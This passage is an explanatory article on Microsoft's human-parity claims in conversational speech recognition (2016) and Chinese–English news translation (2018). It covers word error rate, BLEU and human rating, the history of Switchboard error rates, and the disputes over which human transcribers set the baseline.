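# Human-parity claims in speech recognition and machine translation

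## The two claims and how transcripts and translations are scored

Human parity in speech recognition and machine translation means that a machine's output is as good as a human's on a stated test, under a stated way of judging. Speech recognition turns recorded speech into written words, and machine translation turns text in one language into text in another. Microsoft claimed parity for speech recognition in 2016 and for translation in 2018, and other researchers disputed both claims. They granted that the systems were strong but questioned which humans the machines were compared with, what the test contained, and how to judge whether one transcript or translation is as good as another.

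In October 2016 Microsoft announced a technology that "recognizes the words in a conversation as well as a person does". *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition* (Xiong, Droppo and colleagues, 2016) reports tests of the company's system on two collections of recorded English telephone calls. The Switchboard calls are between strangers discussing an assigned topic, and the CallHome calls are between friends and relatives talking about whatever they like. The system's error rate was 5.9% on Switchboard and 11.1% on CallHome, while professional transcribers had error rates of 5.9% and 11.3% on the same recordings. A heading in the announcement described this as "Parity, not perfection", since the system still made mistakes, at about the rate of a professional.

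The translation claim followed in March 2018, when Microsoft (2018) reported that it could translate Chinese news into English as well as a person. *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation* (Hassan, Aue and colleagues, 2018) used a public test set of about 2,000 newspaper sentences from WMT, the yearly Conference on Machine Translation. WMT runs shared tasks in which human judges compare systems on new texts. Bilingual raters scored the machine's sentences and a professional translator's, and the two sets of scores did not differ significantly. Arul Menezes, who helped lead the project, described the conditions as a best case because the language pair had plenty of training data and general news uses ordinary vocabulary.

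Within months of the speech claim, *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines* (Saon, Kurata and colleagues, 2017), a paper from IBM and the transcription company Appen, reported new measurements of human transcribers and concluded that people may do considerably better than Microsoft had found. In the *AI Magazine* article *Is AI at human parity yet?* (2022), Beaver objected to how the public understood the claim, because matching people on recorded telephone calls does not make a system their equal in general. He added, in Microsoft's defence, that its speech group had said this openly. For translation, *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human–Machine Parity in Language Translation* (Läubli, Castilho and colleagues, 2020) re-examined the 2018 translations and attributed the finding of parity to weaknesses in the evaluation, even though its design followed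 the best practice of the time.

### What goes in and what comes out

A speech recogniser converts a sound recording into a string of words. The 2016 system analysed the sound in overlapping windows of 25 milliseconds, starting a new one every 10 milliseconds. A recogniser's acoustic model estimates which speech sounds the recording contains. Its language model estimates how probable a sequence of words is in English, which allows the recogniser to choose between "two" and "too". The output is the word string that rates best on the two estimates combined. For scoring, it contains no punctuation or notes of laughter.

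A translation system converts written text from one language into another. Most systems in 2018 translated one sentence at a time. A neural network converts the source sentence into a numerical representation, then produces the translation word by word, choosing each word based on the source sentence and the words already chosen. Such a system has no access to the surrounding sentences, while a human translator with the whole article can, for instance, check how she rendered a name two paragraphs earlier.

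For the recogniser there is, near enough, one right answer: the words that the speaker said. That makes it possible to count mistakes.

### Word error rate

To count them, one needs a reference, the human-made transcript against which other output is compared. (In translation the word has the same sense, with a human-made translation in place of the transcript.) A scoring program lines up the output with the reference so as to leave as few mismatches as it can, and sorts the mismatches into three kinds. A substitution is a wrong word in place of a right one, a deletion is a missing word, and an insertion is a word that the reference does not have. With $S$, $D$ and $I$ for the three counts and $N$ for the number of words in the reference, the word error rate (WER) is

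$$\text{WER} = \frac{S + D + I}{N}$$

and lower is better. Suppose a speaker says "i think we should leave before the rain starts again", which is ten words, and the recogniser returns "i think that we should leave before rain started again". Lined up, the two look like this:

| Reference | i | think | – | we | should | leave | before | the | rain | starts | again |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
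| Output | i | think | that | we | should | leave | before | – | rain | started | again |

There is one insertion ("that"), one deletion ("the") and one substitution ("started" for "starts"), so the word error rate is 3/10, or 30%. Although both strings are ten words long, comparing them position by position, without aligning them first, would have found six mismatches instead of three. Because insertions count as errors but don't increase the denominator, a recogniser that inserts enough extra words can score above 100%.

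The example also shows the measure's best-known weakness. The error rate is 30%, yet the sentence has kept almost all of its meaning. If the recogniser had instead made only one error, "shouldn't" for "should", the rate would have been 10% and the advice would have been the opposite. *Human parity in conversational speech recognition* (2016), a post on the linguists' blog Language Log, welcomed the Microsoft result but suggested that it was perhaps time to look beyond the overall rate, since some errors matter more than others. Beaver makes the same complaint from the user's side. A user is stuck if a system gets only 1% of the words wrong but the task depends on those words, and may notice nothing at 15% if the errors are like "uh" for "a".

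The error count also depends partly on scoring rules, such as whether "Apt." and "Apartment" are treated as the same word. Microsoft followed the rules of the US standards institute NIST, which treat hesitations such as "um" as optional, so omitting them does not count as an error.

A word error rate measures disagreement with one particular reference transcript, which is also written by people and can contain mistakes. Where they misheard a word, the scoring program counts an error against any person or system that got it right. A reader of the Language Log post raised this problem by asking who wrote the perfect transcript that shows professional transcribers get 5.9% wrong.

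To measure human performance, researchers ask people who did not write the reference transcripts to transcribe the recordings, then score their work by the same rules. The result is a human baseline, which is the measured performance of particular people under particular conditions, to which a machine is compared. A different group of transcribers, or the same group with more time, would produce a different baseline, although the 2016 headline made it sound like a constant. Saon and colleagues raise this problem in their abstract, where they ask "what IS human performance".

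### Why translation has no such count

Läubli and colleagues print two professional translations of the same Chinese sentence: "Currently more mainstream perspectives point to three channels for the introduction of sweet potatoes" and "There are currently three theories in regards to how the sweet potato was introduced." If the first is the reference, the second has 13 errors against the reference's 14 words, a word error rate of about 93%. The Microsoft system's translation also has 13 errors, but it wrongly gives the sweet potato "three main lines" instead of three routes. Word error rate therefore scores a professional translation as almost entirely wrong, and does not distinguish it from one that contains a clear mistranslation.

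A sentence of any length has many acceptable translations, and a reference translation is one of them. Ming Zhou, who headed one of the groups behind the 2018 system, said in Microsoft's announcement that people can express the same thing in different words and that "you cannot necessarily say which one is better".

One of the two remaining ways to judge a translation is to compare it automatically with a reference. The usual score, BLEU, rises with the number of short word sequences that a system's output shares with one or more reference translations. BLEU is inexpensive and helps developers compare versions of a system, but a good translation that uses different words from the references scores badly. Hassan and colleagues call reference-based evaluation "nearly useless" for translations of human or near-human quality.

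The other way is to ask people to judge the translations. They may score one at a time from 0 to 100, a method known as direct assessment, or rank several side by side. If raters judge a translation by its likeness to a reference, errors in the reference distort the score, and Hassan and colleagues found that some references were remarkably poor. In their 2018 test, they therefore showed raters the Chinese source and no reference, so the raters had to know both languages. The raters scored the professional translation like any other entry, whereas a speech test uses the reference transcript as the standard for scoring.

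### Two definitions of parity

The 2016 claim for speech recognition rested on comparing a system's error rate with that of humans. According to Beaver, a system is generally said to have reached human parity on a collection of recordings when it meets or exceeds the human performance measured on that collection.

Ratings vary from rater to rater and sentence to sentence, so translation needed a more careful definition of parity, and Hassan and colleagues offered two. The first, which they call intuitive, is that a machine has achieved parity if a bilingual person judges its translation to be equivalent in quality to a human's. The second is statistical. People score every translation in a test set, and the machine has achieved parity if there is no statistically significant difference between the scores for its translations and those for the corresponding human ones. They followed the convention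 that a difference is significant if chance alone would produce one at least as large no more than 5% of the time. They adopted the second definition and claim parity only in that sense.

They were fairly explicit about the definition's limits. Parity does not imply that the machine is better than the translator or that its output is free of errors. It holds for one test set and one set of human translations, and does not automatically carry over to other subjects or languages. Their word for the result, "indistinguishable", does not mean that readers cannot tell which text came from the machine, since a rater might recognise the machine's style at once and still give it the same score.

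The second definition also has a weakness, because it treats a failure to find a difference as a finding that there is none. With few ratings or careless raters, a real difference can go unnoticed, so a machine can pass a poor test more easily than a good one. The first definition at least requires the judge to find the human and machine output equivalent, but it doesn't specify how many judges or sentences would be enough.

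### The choices in every parity test

Neither definition covers how to set up the comparison, so anyone who runs a parity test has to choose the human transcribers or translators, the material, the judges and the amount of context.

"Professional" covers a wide range of people and working conditions. A transcriber working at ordinary commercial speed will usually make more mistakes than one who replays each call several times and has a senior colleague check the result, and it is not obvious which of them a machine should match. The tester must also decide whether to compare the machine with the average transcriber or the best. Translators differ in native language, subject knowledge and available time. Some also correct machine output instead of translating from scratch, which makes the human baseline partly machine-made.

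The test material can favour either the machine or the humans. Strangers on the telephone tend to speak more formally than relatives do, and most transcribed calls available for training resemble those between strangers. In translation, a source text that is itself a translation should be easier for a machine to translate, because translated text tends to be simpler and more uniform than original writing (its distinctive traits are called translationese).

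In speech recognition, choosing the judge means choosing the reference transcript and the scoring rules. In translation, the judges may be crowd workers recruited online, researchers or professional translators, and whoever runs the evaluation must also decide what to ask them. They might rate adequacy, which is whether the translation conveys what the source says, or fluency, which is whether it reads well. A translation can do well on one and badly on the other.

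Context is the easiest of the four to overlook. If raters see single sentences in random order, their scores don't penalise a system for giving the same product two different names in one article, or reward a translator for keeping the name consistent. Speech tests can also remove context. Xiong and colleagues gave their transcribers the same short clips, from one side of the call, that the recogniser received. They reported that this made the work easier because the voices were separate, but also harder because the transcribers did not hear the two sides of the conversation in sequence.

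## Speech recognition error rates from the 1990s to 2017

Speech researchers were scoring their recognisers on shared recordings long before Microsoft compared one with professional transcribers. These scores compare each recogniser with earlier ones, so nobody has to decide which humans to compare it with. As long as the recordings and scoring rules stay the same, a falling word error rate is good evidence of progress on that kind of speech, and the dates show whether the progress was sudden or gradual. But researchers changed the recordings several times, except for telephone speech, where they tested on the same few hours of calls for 17 years.

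### The NIST evaluations

NIST, which has worked with speech researchers since the mid-1980s, ran most of the tests. *The Rich Transcription 2007 Meeting Recognition Evaluation*, by Fiscus, Ajot and Garofolo, describes NIST's procedure. NIST helps to supply training recordings, agrees on a measure with the research groups, provides scoring software, and then gives every group the same recordings to transcribe. After the formal test, developers can use those recordings to improve their systems.

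The tasks were deliberately made harder over time. Xiong and colleagues list the main ones in order, starting with "resource management", which had a small vocabulary and a tightly controlled grammar. Next came newspaper text read aloud, then broadcast news, then telephone conversation, which is difficult because people don't plan what they say and keep hesitating and correcting themselves. Pallett (1992), in *DARPA February 1992 Pilot Corpus CSR "Dry Run" Benchmark Test Results*, describes one change of task. Researchers had spent several years on resource management and air-travel enquiries when DARPA, the US defence research agency that funded the work, planned a much larger collection based on the *Wall Street Journal*. Moving to a harder task tends to raise the error rate even though the recognisers haven't got worse.

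Machines still recognized speech much less accurately than people in 1997, when Lippmann's *Speech recognition by machines and humans* compared the two on six speech collections with vocabularies from 10 words to more than 65,000. Even on read speech recorded in quiet conditions, the machines often made more than ten times as many errors as people.

Error rates on a single task could fall quickly. *1998 Broadcast News Benchmark Test Results* (Pallett, Fiscus and colleagues, 1998) gives a lowest error rate of 13.5% for broadcast news, down from 16.2% a year earlier. Telephone conversation was much harder. In March 2000, NIST (2000) scored systems from five research groups on about 43,000 words of Switchboard and CallHome calls. Cambridge University's system had the lowest error rate, 25.4%, three others had rates of 29% to 30%, and Mississippi State's had 49.1%. Microsoft later claimed human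 parity on this test set.

The next test series, Rich Transcription, began in 2002. According to NIST's *Rich Transcription Evaluation*, it included telephone conversation until autumn 2004 and concentrated on English-language meetings from 2005 to 2009. Fiscus and colleagues explain that researchers had started looking at meetings in 2002 because error on broadcast news had fallen to about six times the human rate and they wanted a harder problem. As machines approach human accuracy, uncertainty about what the speaker said accounts for a disproportionate share of the counted errors, so error rates are hardest to interpret in the range where someone might claim parity. Reducing that uncertainty takes very large test sets or painstakingly checked references, and the expense of both was part of the reason for seeking a harder problem.

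Error rates were higher for meetings, because the microphones stood on the table and people talked over one another. The lowest error rate with distant microphones was 30.0% in 2005, which Fiscus, Radde and Garofolo call an impressive 33% relative reduction from 2004. In 2007 it was 40.6% for conference meetings. That figure includes passages with up to four people speaking at once, and the 2007 test used different recordings, so the increase is not evidence that recognisers had got worse.

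NIST's series has no new telephone test after 2004 to show whether recognition of conversation was improving, so some of the apparent stall in the later 2000s may be a gap in measurement. But comparing the 2000 result with the baseline systems researchers used around 2011 also gives evidence that progress was slow.

### How the older recogniser worked

Those baselines shared a design that had dominated the field for decades. Hinton, Deng and colleagues (2012) describe it in *Deep Neural Networks for Acoustic Modeling in Speech Recognition*, a joint review by groups from the University of Toronto, Microsoft, Google and IBM.

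The recogniser first turns each short window of sound, called a frame, into a list of numbers describing its mix of frequencies. The review's Switchboard baseline used 39 numbers per frame.

A pronunciation dictionary lists each word as a string of phones, the basic speech sounds, so "cat" becomes three phones.

A hidden Markov model then describes how a phone unfolds in time. It typically divides the phone into three states, roughly its beginning, middle and end. At each frame the model either stays in the current state or moves to the next, each with some probability, so the same model can fit both a drawn-out vowel and a clipped one. The states are "hidden" because the recogniser must infer them from the sound. A phone also sounds different depending on its neighbours, so the better systems modelled each phone separately for each pair of neighbours (a triphone) and let similar triphones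 share states. The Switchboard baseline had 9,304 shared states.

The Gaussian mixture model links the states to the sound. For each state it gives the probability density of a frame's numbers, assuming that the speaker is in that state. A single Gaussian is a bell curve, here in 39 dimensions. One would fit badly, because different speakers produce the same sound differently, so the model adds up several. With 40 Gaussians per state, as in the baseline, the density of frame $x$ in state $s$ is

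$$p(x \mid s) = \sum_{k=1}^{40} c_{sk}\,\mathcal{N}(x;\,\mu_{sk},\Sigma_{sk})$$

where $\mu_{sk}$ and $\Sigma_{sk}$ are the centre and spread of each Gaussian, and the weights $c_{sk}$ sum to one. Training fits these values with the expectation-maximisation algorithm, which alternates between estimating which state and Gaussian produced each frame and refitting the Gaussians to those estimates.

The last part is an n-gram language model, which estimates from counts in large collections of text how probable each word is given the $n-1$ words before it. A trigram model uses the two previous words. After "leave before", it gives "the" a much higher probability than "starts", but it cannot use anything said earlier in the conversation.

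To transcribe a recording, the recogniser searches for the word sequence $W$ that best explains the whole series of frames $X$:

$$\hat{W} = \arg\max_{W}\; P(W)\,p(X \mid W)$$

The language model supplies $P(W)$, and the dictionary, Markov model and Gaussian mixtures together supply $p(X \mid W)$. There are too many possible sequences to try them all, so the search extends the promising ones and drops the rest.

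### What deep networks replaced

The deep-learning systems of 2010 to 2012 replaced only the Gaussian mixtures. The dictionary, the Markov model, the n-gram model and the search all stayed. In a typical system, a neural network took in 11 consecutive frames and gave, for every state, the probability that the speaker was in it at the middle frame. The search needs the reverse, the probability of the sound given the state, and Bayes' rule supplies it up to a constant:

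$$p(x \mid s) \;\propto\; \frac{P(s \mid x)}{P(s)}$$

Here $P(s)$ is how often the state occurs in the training data. The new systems also needed an older Gaussian-mixture recogniser to align the training transcripts with the audio, which labelled each frame with the state the network had to learn.

The idea was about twenty years old. Researchers had earlier used networks with a single hidden layer (one layer of units between input and output) for this job, but the gain was too small to replace Gaussian mixtures. At the time they lacked the hardware and training methods for deeper networks, but they had both by 2010.

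George Dahl and colleagues had the first success with a large vocabulary, on spoken queries to Microsoft's Bing search service. As Hinton and colleagues report it, the share of sentences transcribed without any error rose from 63.8% to 69.6%. Seide, Li and Yu (2011), in *Conversational Speech Transcription Using Context-Dependent Deep Neural Networks*, then applied the method to telephone conversation and cut the word error rate from 27.4% to 18.5% on calls from NIST's 2003 test. The 2012 review collects these results with others from Google and IBM:

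| Task | Hours of training speech | Error with Gaussian mixtures | Error with deep network | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telephone calls, 2003 test | 309 | 27.4% | 18.5% | 32% |
| Switchboard, 2000 test | 309 | 23.6% | 16.1% | 32% |
| Google Voice Input | 5,870 (far more for the mixtures) | 16.0% | 12.3% | 23% |
| Bing voice search (sentences with an error) | 24 | 36.2% | 30.4% | 16% |
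| YouTube videos | 1,400 | 52.3% | 47.6% | 9% |
| Broadcast news | 50 | 18.8% | 17.5% | 7% |

The spread is wide, probably in part because some baselines were stronger than others. The broadcast news and YouTube baselines already adapted to each speaker, while the Switchboard and Google ones did not.

The gain on Switchboard came in several steps. A network with one hidden layer had an error rate of 26.0%, worse than the Gaussian mixtures' 23.6%. Adding five neighbouring frames on each side lowered the network's error rate to 22.4%. Using seven hidden layers lowered it to 17.1%, retraining on more accurate state labels to 16.4%, and removing the smallest weights to 16.1%.

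Neighbouring frames help because speech sounds overlap in time, but Gaussian mixtures are bad at using them. The Gaussians usually treat the input numbers as uncorrelated to keep the number of parameters manageable, although adjacent frames are strongly correlated. Mixtures also use data inefficiently, since each Gaussian learns from only the small fraction of frames near it, whereas a large share of the data constrains each weight in a neural network.

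The first systems used "pretraining", in which each layer learned to model the sound before the network saw any state labels. Its success did much to revive interest in deep networks, but it lowered the error rate on Switchboard by less than one percentage point and received too much of the early credit. Looking back in 2012, Hinton and colleagues attributed most of the gain to the neighbouring frames and to having the network predict the shared triphone states.

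### Results on Switchboard to 2017

After 2012, researchers replaced these plain networks with more specialised ones. Convolutional networks apply the same small filters across time and frequency, so they can detect a sound pattern wherever it occurs. Recurrent networks, usually LSTMs, carry information from frame to frame. Researchers also used both types in language models, where a recurrent network can use much more than the last two or three words.

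The table shows how far the error rate fell and the main technique behind each result. All figures are for the 2000 test set. The first two cover its Switchboard and CallHome calls together, and the others cover Switchboard alone.

| Year | Word error rate | System | Main technique |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1998 | 30.0% (with CallHome) | Dragon's 1998 system, as NIST scored it in 2000 | Older design |
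| 2000 | 25.4% (with CallHome) | Cambridge University, from NIST | Older design |
| Before 2012 | 17.1% | Strongest Gaussian-mixture system in Hinton and colleagues | 2,000 hours of training speech, speaker adaptation, several passes over each call |
| 2011 | 16.1% | Seide, Li and Yu, from Hinton and colleagues | Seven-layer network, 309 hours, one pass |
| 2015 | 8.0% | IBM, from Saon and colleagues | Recurrent and convolutional networks combined |
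| 2016 | 6.6% | IBM, from Saon and colleagues | Three types of network combined, with a neural language model |
| 2016 | 5.9%, later 5.8% | Xiong and colleagues | Many convolutional and LSTM networks, with LSTM language models |
| 2017 | 5.5% | Saon and colleagues | Two LSTMs and a deeper convolutional network, with five neural language models |
| 2017 | 5.1% | Microsoft | One more type of network, and a language model that uses the whole conversation |

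Microsoft's 2016 result has two values because the company slightly lowered the announced figure in its revised paper of February 2017. Microsoft reported its 5.1% error rate later that year, after IBM had measured the same rate for its best human transcriber.

The change of scope after 2000 makes the early decline in the table look steeper than it was. The later papers also report CallHome results, so a 2017 system can still be compared with the older ones on both test sets combined. IBM's error rates of 5.5% on Switchboard and 10.3% on CallHome average about 7.9% when weighted by the number of words. The best single system of 2000 had an error rate of 25.4% on the same recordings, so the rate fell by a little over two-thirds in 17 years.

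### A jump or a steeper decline

Whether 2010 to 2012 counts as a jump depends on the comparison. With the training speech and the language model held fixed, replacing Gaussian mixtures with a deep network removed about a third of the errors on Switchboard, which is a jump for a change to one component. Seide (2013), in *Context-Dependent Deep Neural Networks for Large Vocabulary Speech Recognition*, put the reduction at over 40% after further work and called it "arguably the largest gain obtained through a single technology" in the field. He had helped build these systems, so one might discount his assessment a little. The 2012 review, whose authors had also built such systems, named the expectation-maximisation algorithm for training Markov models, by then nearly four decades old, as the biggest single advance.

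The first deep network's improvement looks far smaller when compared with the strongest system of the older kind in that review. In 2011, it cut the lowest error rate from 17.1% to 16.1%, a relative reduction of 6%. But the older system had needed nearly seven times as much training speech and several passes over each call, so the result strongly suggested that the new method could do better with the same resources.

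The large fall in the error rate came afterwards, from 16.1% in 2011 to 8.0% in 2015 and 5.1% in 2017. The absolute decline slowed from about 2 percentage points a year before 2015 to 1.5 points a year after, because there were fewer errors left to remove. The relative decline, if anything, sped up, from about 16% a year to 20%. The relative decline is the better guide to how fast the technology was improving, though the absolute decline is closer to what a user would notice.

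Before 2011 the decline was much slower. The error rate fell from 25.4% for Cambridge's system in 2000 to 17.1% for the strong older system, a relative reduction of about a third over as much as 11 years, or about 3.5% a year. This overstates progress on Switchboard, because the 2000 figure includes the harder CallHome calls. But 17.1% may not have been the best result for a Gaussian-mixture system. Saon and colleagues say that error rates were at 14% "just a few years" before 2017, without giving a date or a system. If a Gaussian-mixture system had reached about that level by 2011, the earlier decline was faster than this estimate, and the first deep network did not set a record.

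I think error rates fell slowly until 2011 and then several times faster, beginning with the switch to deep networks. Xiong and colleagues' results for the separate parts of their system fit this reading, because several changes contributed. With 300 hours of training speech and an n-gram language model, one of their convolutional networks had an error rate of 10.0% on Switchboard, compared with 16.1% in 2011 with about the same amount of training speech, although their n-gram model was also larger. Training on 2,000 hours reduced the error rate to 8.6%, adding LSTM language models reduced it to 6.6%, and combining the network with the others reduced it to 5.8%.

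### Seventeen years on the same calls

The Switchboard part of the 2000 test contains 2.1 hours of speech, 40 speakers and about 21,400 words, so the improvement from 5.5% to 5.1% in 2017 amounts to roughly 85 fewer errors. Many groups tried many versions of their systems over 17 years, and when researchers publish the version that scores best on a test this small, some of the measured improvement will be due to chance.

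To address this worry, Saon and colleagues also tested their system on four sets of calls that, by their account, nobody had used for over a decade. Its error rates on these sets ranged from 7.1% to 8.3%, compared with 5.5% on Switchboard, and they consider about 8%, the average over all their test sets, a more realistic figure. Their newer language models cut errors by 13% to 18% on the four older sets, close to the 18% cut on Switchboard. The Switchboard series therefore seems a more reliable guide to the direction and rate of progress than to how accurate recognisers had become.

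Scoring conventions can change an error rate as much as a new model can. On one of the older test sets, ignoring the full stops in abbreviations such as "T. V." lowered the IBM system's error rate from 8.0% to 7.1%, although its output was unchanged.

The test set is also flawed because 36 of its 40 Switchboard speakers appear in the standard training data, some in as many as eight conversations. Saon and colleagues argue that this makes recognisers look better than they are, since the networks can memorise how those people talk. Stolcke and Droppo (2017), in *Comparing Human and Machine Errors in Conversational Speech Transcription*, tested this on Microsoft's 2016 system. Its average error was 5.9% for the speakers in the training data and 7.5% for the other four. But the professional transcribers, who had not trained on anyone's voice, showed almost the same gap, so the four speakers were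 probably harder to understand. This is good evidence against a large effect, but four speakers are too few to rule out a modest one.

The Switchboard error rates don't measure how well machines handled speech in general. When Microsoft announced its 5.1% error rate, it listed distant microphones in noisy places, accented speech, and languages with little training data as unsolved problems. NIST's meeting tests covered the first of these, but they used different recordings, so their error rates can't be used to extend the Switchboard series.

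The lowest error rates from 2015 on also come from combinations of models. According to Stolcke and Droppo, the individual parts of Microsoft's 2016 system had error rates between 6.4% and 7.7% on Switchboard, against 5.8% for the whole. That gain of 0.6 points over the best part is larger than the 0.3 points by which IBM then beat Microsoft, or the 0.4 by which Microsoft beat IBM. NIST had already merged the groups' outputs in 2000, but this only improved on the best of them by 0.3 points, from 25.4% to 25.1%. Combining models also took much more computing. For each of the main types of network in the 2016 system, transcribing a recording took somewhat longer than the recording itself, even on a graphics processor, and the full system repeated this for every network it combined. A live service would probably have had to use fewer networks and accept a higher error rate.

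## Professional transcribers and machines on the same recordings

A claim of human parity also requires measuring people on the same speech. Before 2016, researchers usually cited an error rate of 4% for people transcribing telephone conversation. The figure comes from Lippmann's 1997 comparison, in which a good recogniser of the time had an error rate of 43% on Switchboard.

The evidence for the 4% error rate is thin, because Lippmann's only source for it is a personal communication. As he describes it, court reporters and temporary employees typed the transcripts. Linguists and speech scientists then checked more than 14,000 words by replaying both sides of the calls, examining the sound waves and voting on difficult passages. They found an average error rate of 4%. If they corrected the existing transcripts instead of writing new ones, they probably kept some doubtful words that an independent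 transcriber would have heard differently. In that case, 4% would be a little low.

Lippmann's human error rates for read speech also depend heavily on method. In one test with sentences from business news, individual listeners got 1.9% of the words wrong, but a majority vote among three listeners reduced this to 0.5%. Experimenters sometimes corrected names that listeners had misspelt, which could halve the human error rate.

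In 2015 the Chinese company Baidu compared its recogniser, Deep Speech 2, with crowd workers on read speech. *Automatic Speech Recognition for Non-Native English* (McGuire, 2025) summarises the results. On two sets of sentences from the *Wall Street Journal*, the workers had error rates of 5.03% and 8.08%, and the machine had 3.60% and 4.98%. On audiobook recordings the rates were 5.83% for the workers and 5.33% for the machine. With read speech, the text being read can serve as the reference, so nobody has to decide what the speaker said. But the crowd workers were a weak baseline. In a 1995 study that Lippmann cites, native listeners got only 2.6% of the words wrong on other *Wall Street Journal* sentences, after a spelling check, so more careful listeners might well have beaten Deep Speech 2.

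### Microsoft's ordinary transcribers

Conversation has no script, so Xiong and colleagues had to score both their machine and their transcribers against a transcript made by other people. They wanted to measure the error rate of professionals doing their normal work. Microsoft already sent dozens of hours of recordings to a large commercial vendor every week, so the researchers added the calls from the 2000 test set to one week's batch without comment. One transcriber typed each clip from scratch, and a second listened to it and corrected mistakes.

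The researchers limited the transcribers to the short one-sided clips that the machine received, but before scoring, they adjusted the human transcripts to remove systematic differences from the reference in how words were written. Stolcke and Droppo, two members of the Microsoft group, say this adjustment took some trial and error and call it "cheating" for the benefit of the transcribers.

The transcribers' error rates were 5.9% on Switchboard and 11.3% on CallHome. In the revised paper, the machine's were 5.8% and 11.0%. The gaps amount to about 20 words on Switchboard and 65 on CallHome, out of more than 21,000 in each. Xiong and colleagues wrote that their system now exceeded human performance by a small margin, but Stolcke and Droppo found no statistically significant difference with any of three standard tests, so the result is better described as a tie.

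Xiong and colleagues also pointed out that the transcribers made almost twice as many errors on CallHome as on Switchboard. A single figure such as 4% therefore can't represent human performance on telephone speech.

### IBM's more careful transcribers

Saon and colleagues thought 5.9% was rather high compared with Lippmann's 4% and commissioned their own measurement from Appen. This time the vendor knew about the experiment. Appen chose four native US English speakers for the quality of their past work and taught them the conventions of the Linguistic Data Consortium, which distributes the test recordings. Three of them independently transcribed all the calls, listening three or four times and spending 12 to 14 hours on each hour of speech. The fourth, a senior transcriber, then checked each transcript, which took up to two more hours per hour of speech.

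| Transcript | Switchboard | CallHome |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's vendor, after correction | 5.9% | 11.3% |
| IBM's transcriber 1, before and after checking | 6.1%, 5.6% | 8.7%, 7.8% |
| IBM's transcriber 2, before and after checking | 5.3%, 5.1% | 6.9%, 6.8% |
| IBM's transcriber 3, before and after checking | 5.7%, 5.2% | 8.0%, 7.6% |
| Microsoft's machine, revised 2016 result | 5.8% | 11.0% |
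| IBM's machine, 2017 | 5.5% | 10.3% |

Saon and colleagues used the best of the checked transcripts as their measure of human performance. Its error rates were 5.1% on Switchboard and 6.8% on CallHome, and the researchers' machine had not reached either. They concluded that parity was attainable on Switchboard but "a distant dream" on CallHome.

The evidence against parity is much stronger for CallHome than for Switchboard. The Switchboard half of this rebuttal depends on taking the best of the three transcribers, whom Saon and colleagues identified from the scores on the test itself. The three transcribers' average error rate after checking was 5.3%, only 0.2 points better than IBM's machine. The machine made fewer errors than two of the three before the senior colleague's corrections, and fewer than transcriber 1 even after them. On CallHome, even the least accurate transcriber's unchecked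 work had a lower error rate (8.7%) than the better of the two machines (10.3%).

### Why the human error rates differ

The error rates that Microsoft and IBM measured for human transcribers differ by 0.8 percentage points on Switchboard and 4.5 on CallHome. Better transcribers, clearer instructions and more listening should reduce errors on both collections, so something else probably lowered IBM's rate on CallHome.

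Stolcke and Droppo suggest that the reason was context. The IBM group had told them that its transcribers had access to entire conversations, while Microsoft's heard isolated clips. With the whole call, a transcriber can get used to a speaker's voice and work out an unfamiliar name from its later uses. This should matter more in CallHome, because relatives talk about people and events without needing to explain them. Microsoft's recogniser couldn't use context from outside the clip either, so the design treated human and machine alike, but Stolcke and Droppo acknowledge that it deprived people of a possible advantage over the technology.

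Saon and colleagues attribute the difference between Microsoft's and IBM's human error rates on CallHome to deletions, the words that transcribers left out. Microsoft's transcribers left out "I" 73 times and "and" 59 times, while IBM's best transcriber left them out 20 and 18 times. Deletions made up 6.5 points of the Microsoft transcribers' 11.3% error rate on CallHome, compared with 2.7 points of their 5.9% on Switchboard. If they had omitted words on CallHome only as often as on Switchboard, their error rate would have been 7.5%, which is within the range of IBM's checked transcripts.

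It isn't clear whether Microsoft's transcribers could not hear these words or did not bother to type them. Xiong and colleagues mention two possible causes, a reluctance to write down anything uncertain and the pressure on professionals to work quickly. To the extent that time pressure was the cause, the 11.3% error rate reflects how professionals work and underestimates how well people can hear.

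Earlier work had found that transcribers agree more when they take more care. Glenn, Strassel and colleagues (2010), in *Transcription Methods for Consistency, Volume and Efficiency*, compared careful and quick transcription in three languages. Xiong and colleagues report that, for English telephone calls from NIST's 2003 test, careful transcripts differed from one another in 4.1% to 4.5% of the words and quick ones in 9.6%. Those calls were between strangers, like Switchboard's, but the percentages measure disagreement between transcribers, not error against an official reference, so they are only roughly comparable with 5.1% and 5.9%. About 95% of the disagreements under very careful transcription were judgement calls about contractions, hesitations, and speech that was fast or hard to make out.

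According to *Automatic speech recognition with non expert transcription*, guidelines for quick transcription introduced in 2004 cut transcription time from fifty times the length of the recording to six times. Each of IBM's transcripts took about 14 to 16 times the length of the recording, including the check.

Most of the machine's training data also came from quick transcription. Xiong and colleagues point out that their system's output was therefore far more accurate than the transcripts it learned from. This is possible because a network trained on thousands of hours of speech can learn the consistent patterns and ignore many of the scattered mistakes.

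### How much effort to expect of people

In their reply to IBM, Stolcke and Droppo agree that its experiment was a much more thorough attempt to find the limits of human accuracy. They say that Microsoft aimed instead to match the transcripts that the industry produces in high volume. They argue that IBM had not found the limit either, since more transcribers could work on each call or the transcribers could discuss their disagreements, and they ask where one should "draw the line on human effort". Lippmann's voting listeners support their argument, because combining three people's answers removed most of the errors that each had made alone.

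Microsoft nevertheless pursued the harder target. When it announced a 5.1% machine error rate on Switchboard later in 2017, it treated the error rate of IBM's best transcriber as the new mark for human parity. Its wording had also become more cautious. The journal version of the paper is titled *Toward Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition*, and its abstract says that such systems are "approximating human parity" if they have enough training data that matches the test. That condition excludes many cases. For example, only 15 of the roughly 2,000 hours of speech on which IBM trained its 2017 system came from CallHome.

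In 2020 researchers used the label "super-human" for a recogniser that produces words while the speaker is still talking. *Toward Zero Oracle Word Error Rate on the Switchboard Benchmark* (Faria, Janin and colleagues, 2022) lists its error rate on Switchboard as 5.0%, which is 0.1 points below that of IBM's best transcriber. That difference, about 21 words, is too small to support the label, but the error rate is impressive for a system that can't wait for the end of the sentence.

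Having people and machines transcribe the same recordings can settle whether a particular system makes fewer counted errors than particular people on those recordings. By 2017, such tests had shown that the best machines were within the range of professionals on Switchboard, where human error rates ran from 5.1% to 6.1%, but well behind careful professionals on CallHome. These tests cannot determine which professionals count as "human". A company deciding whether to replace its transcription vendor should compare the machine with the vendor's usual work, and by that standard Microsoft's comparison is fair. Someone who wants to know whether machines can recognise speech as well as people can should use the most careful transcribers available and let them hear the whole call.

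### What people and machines get wrong

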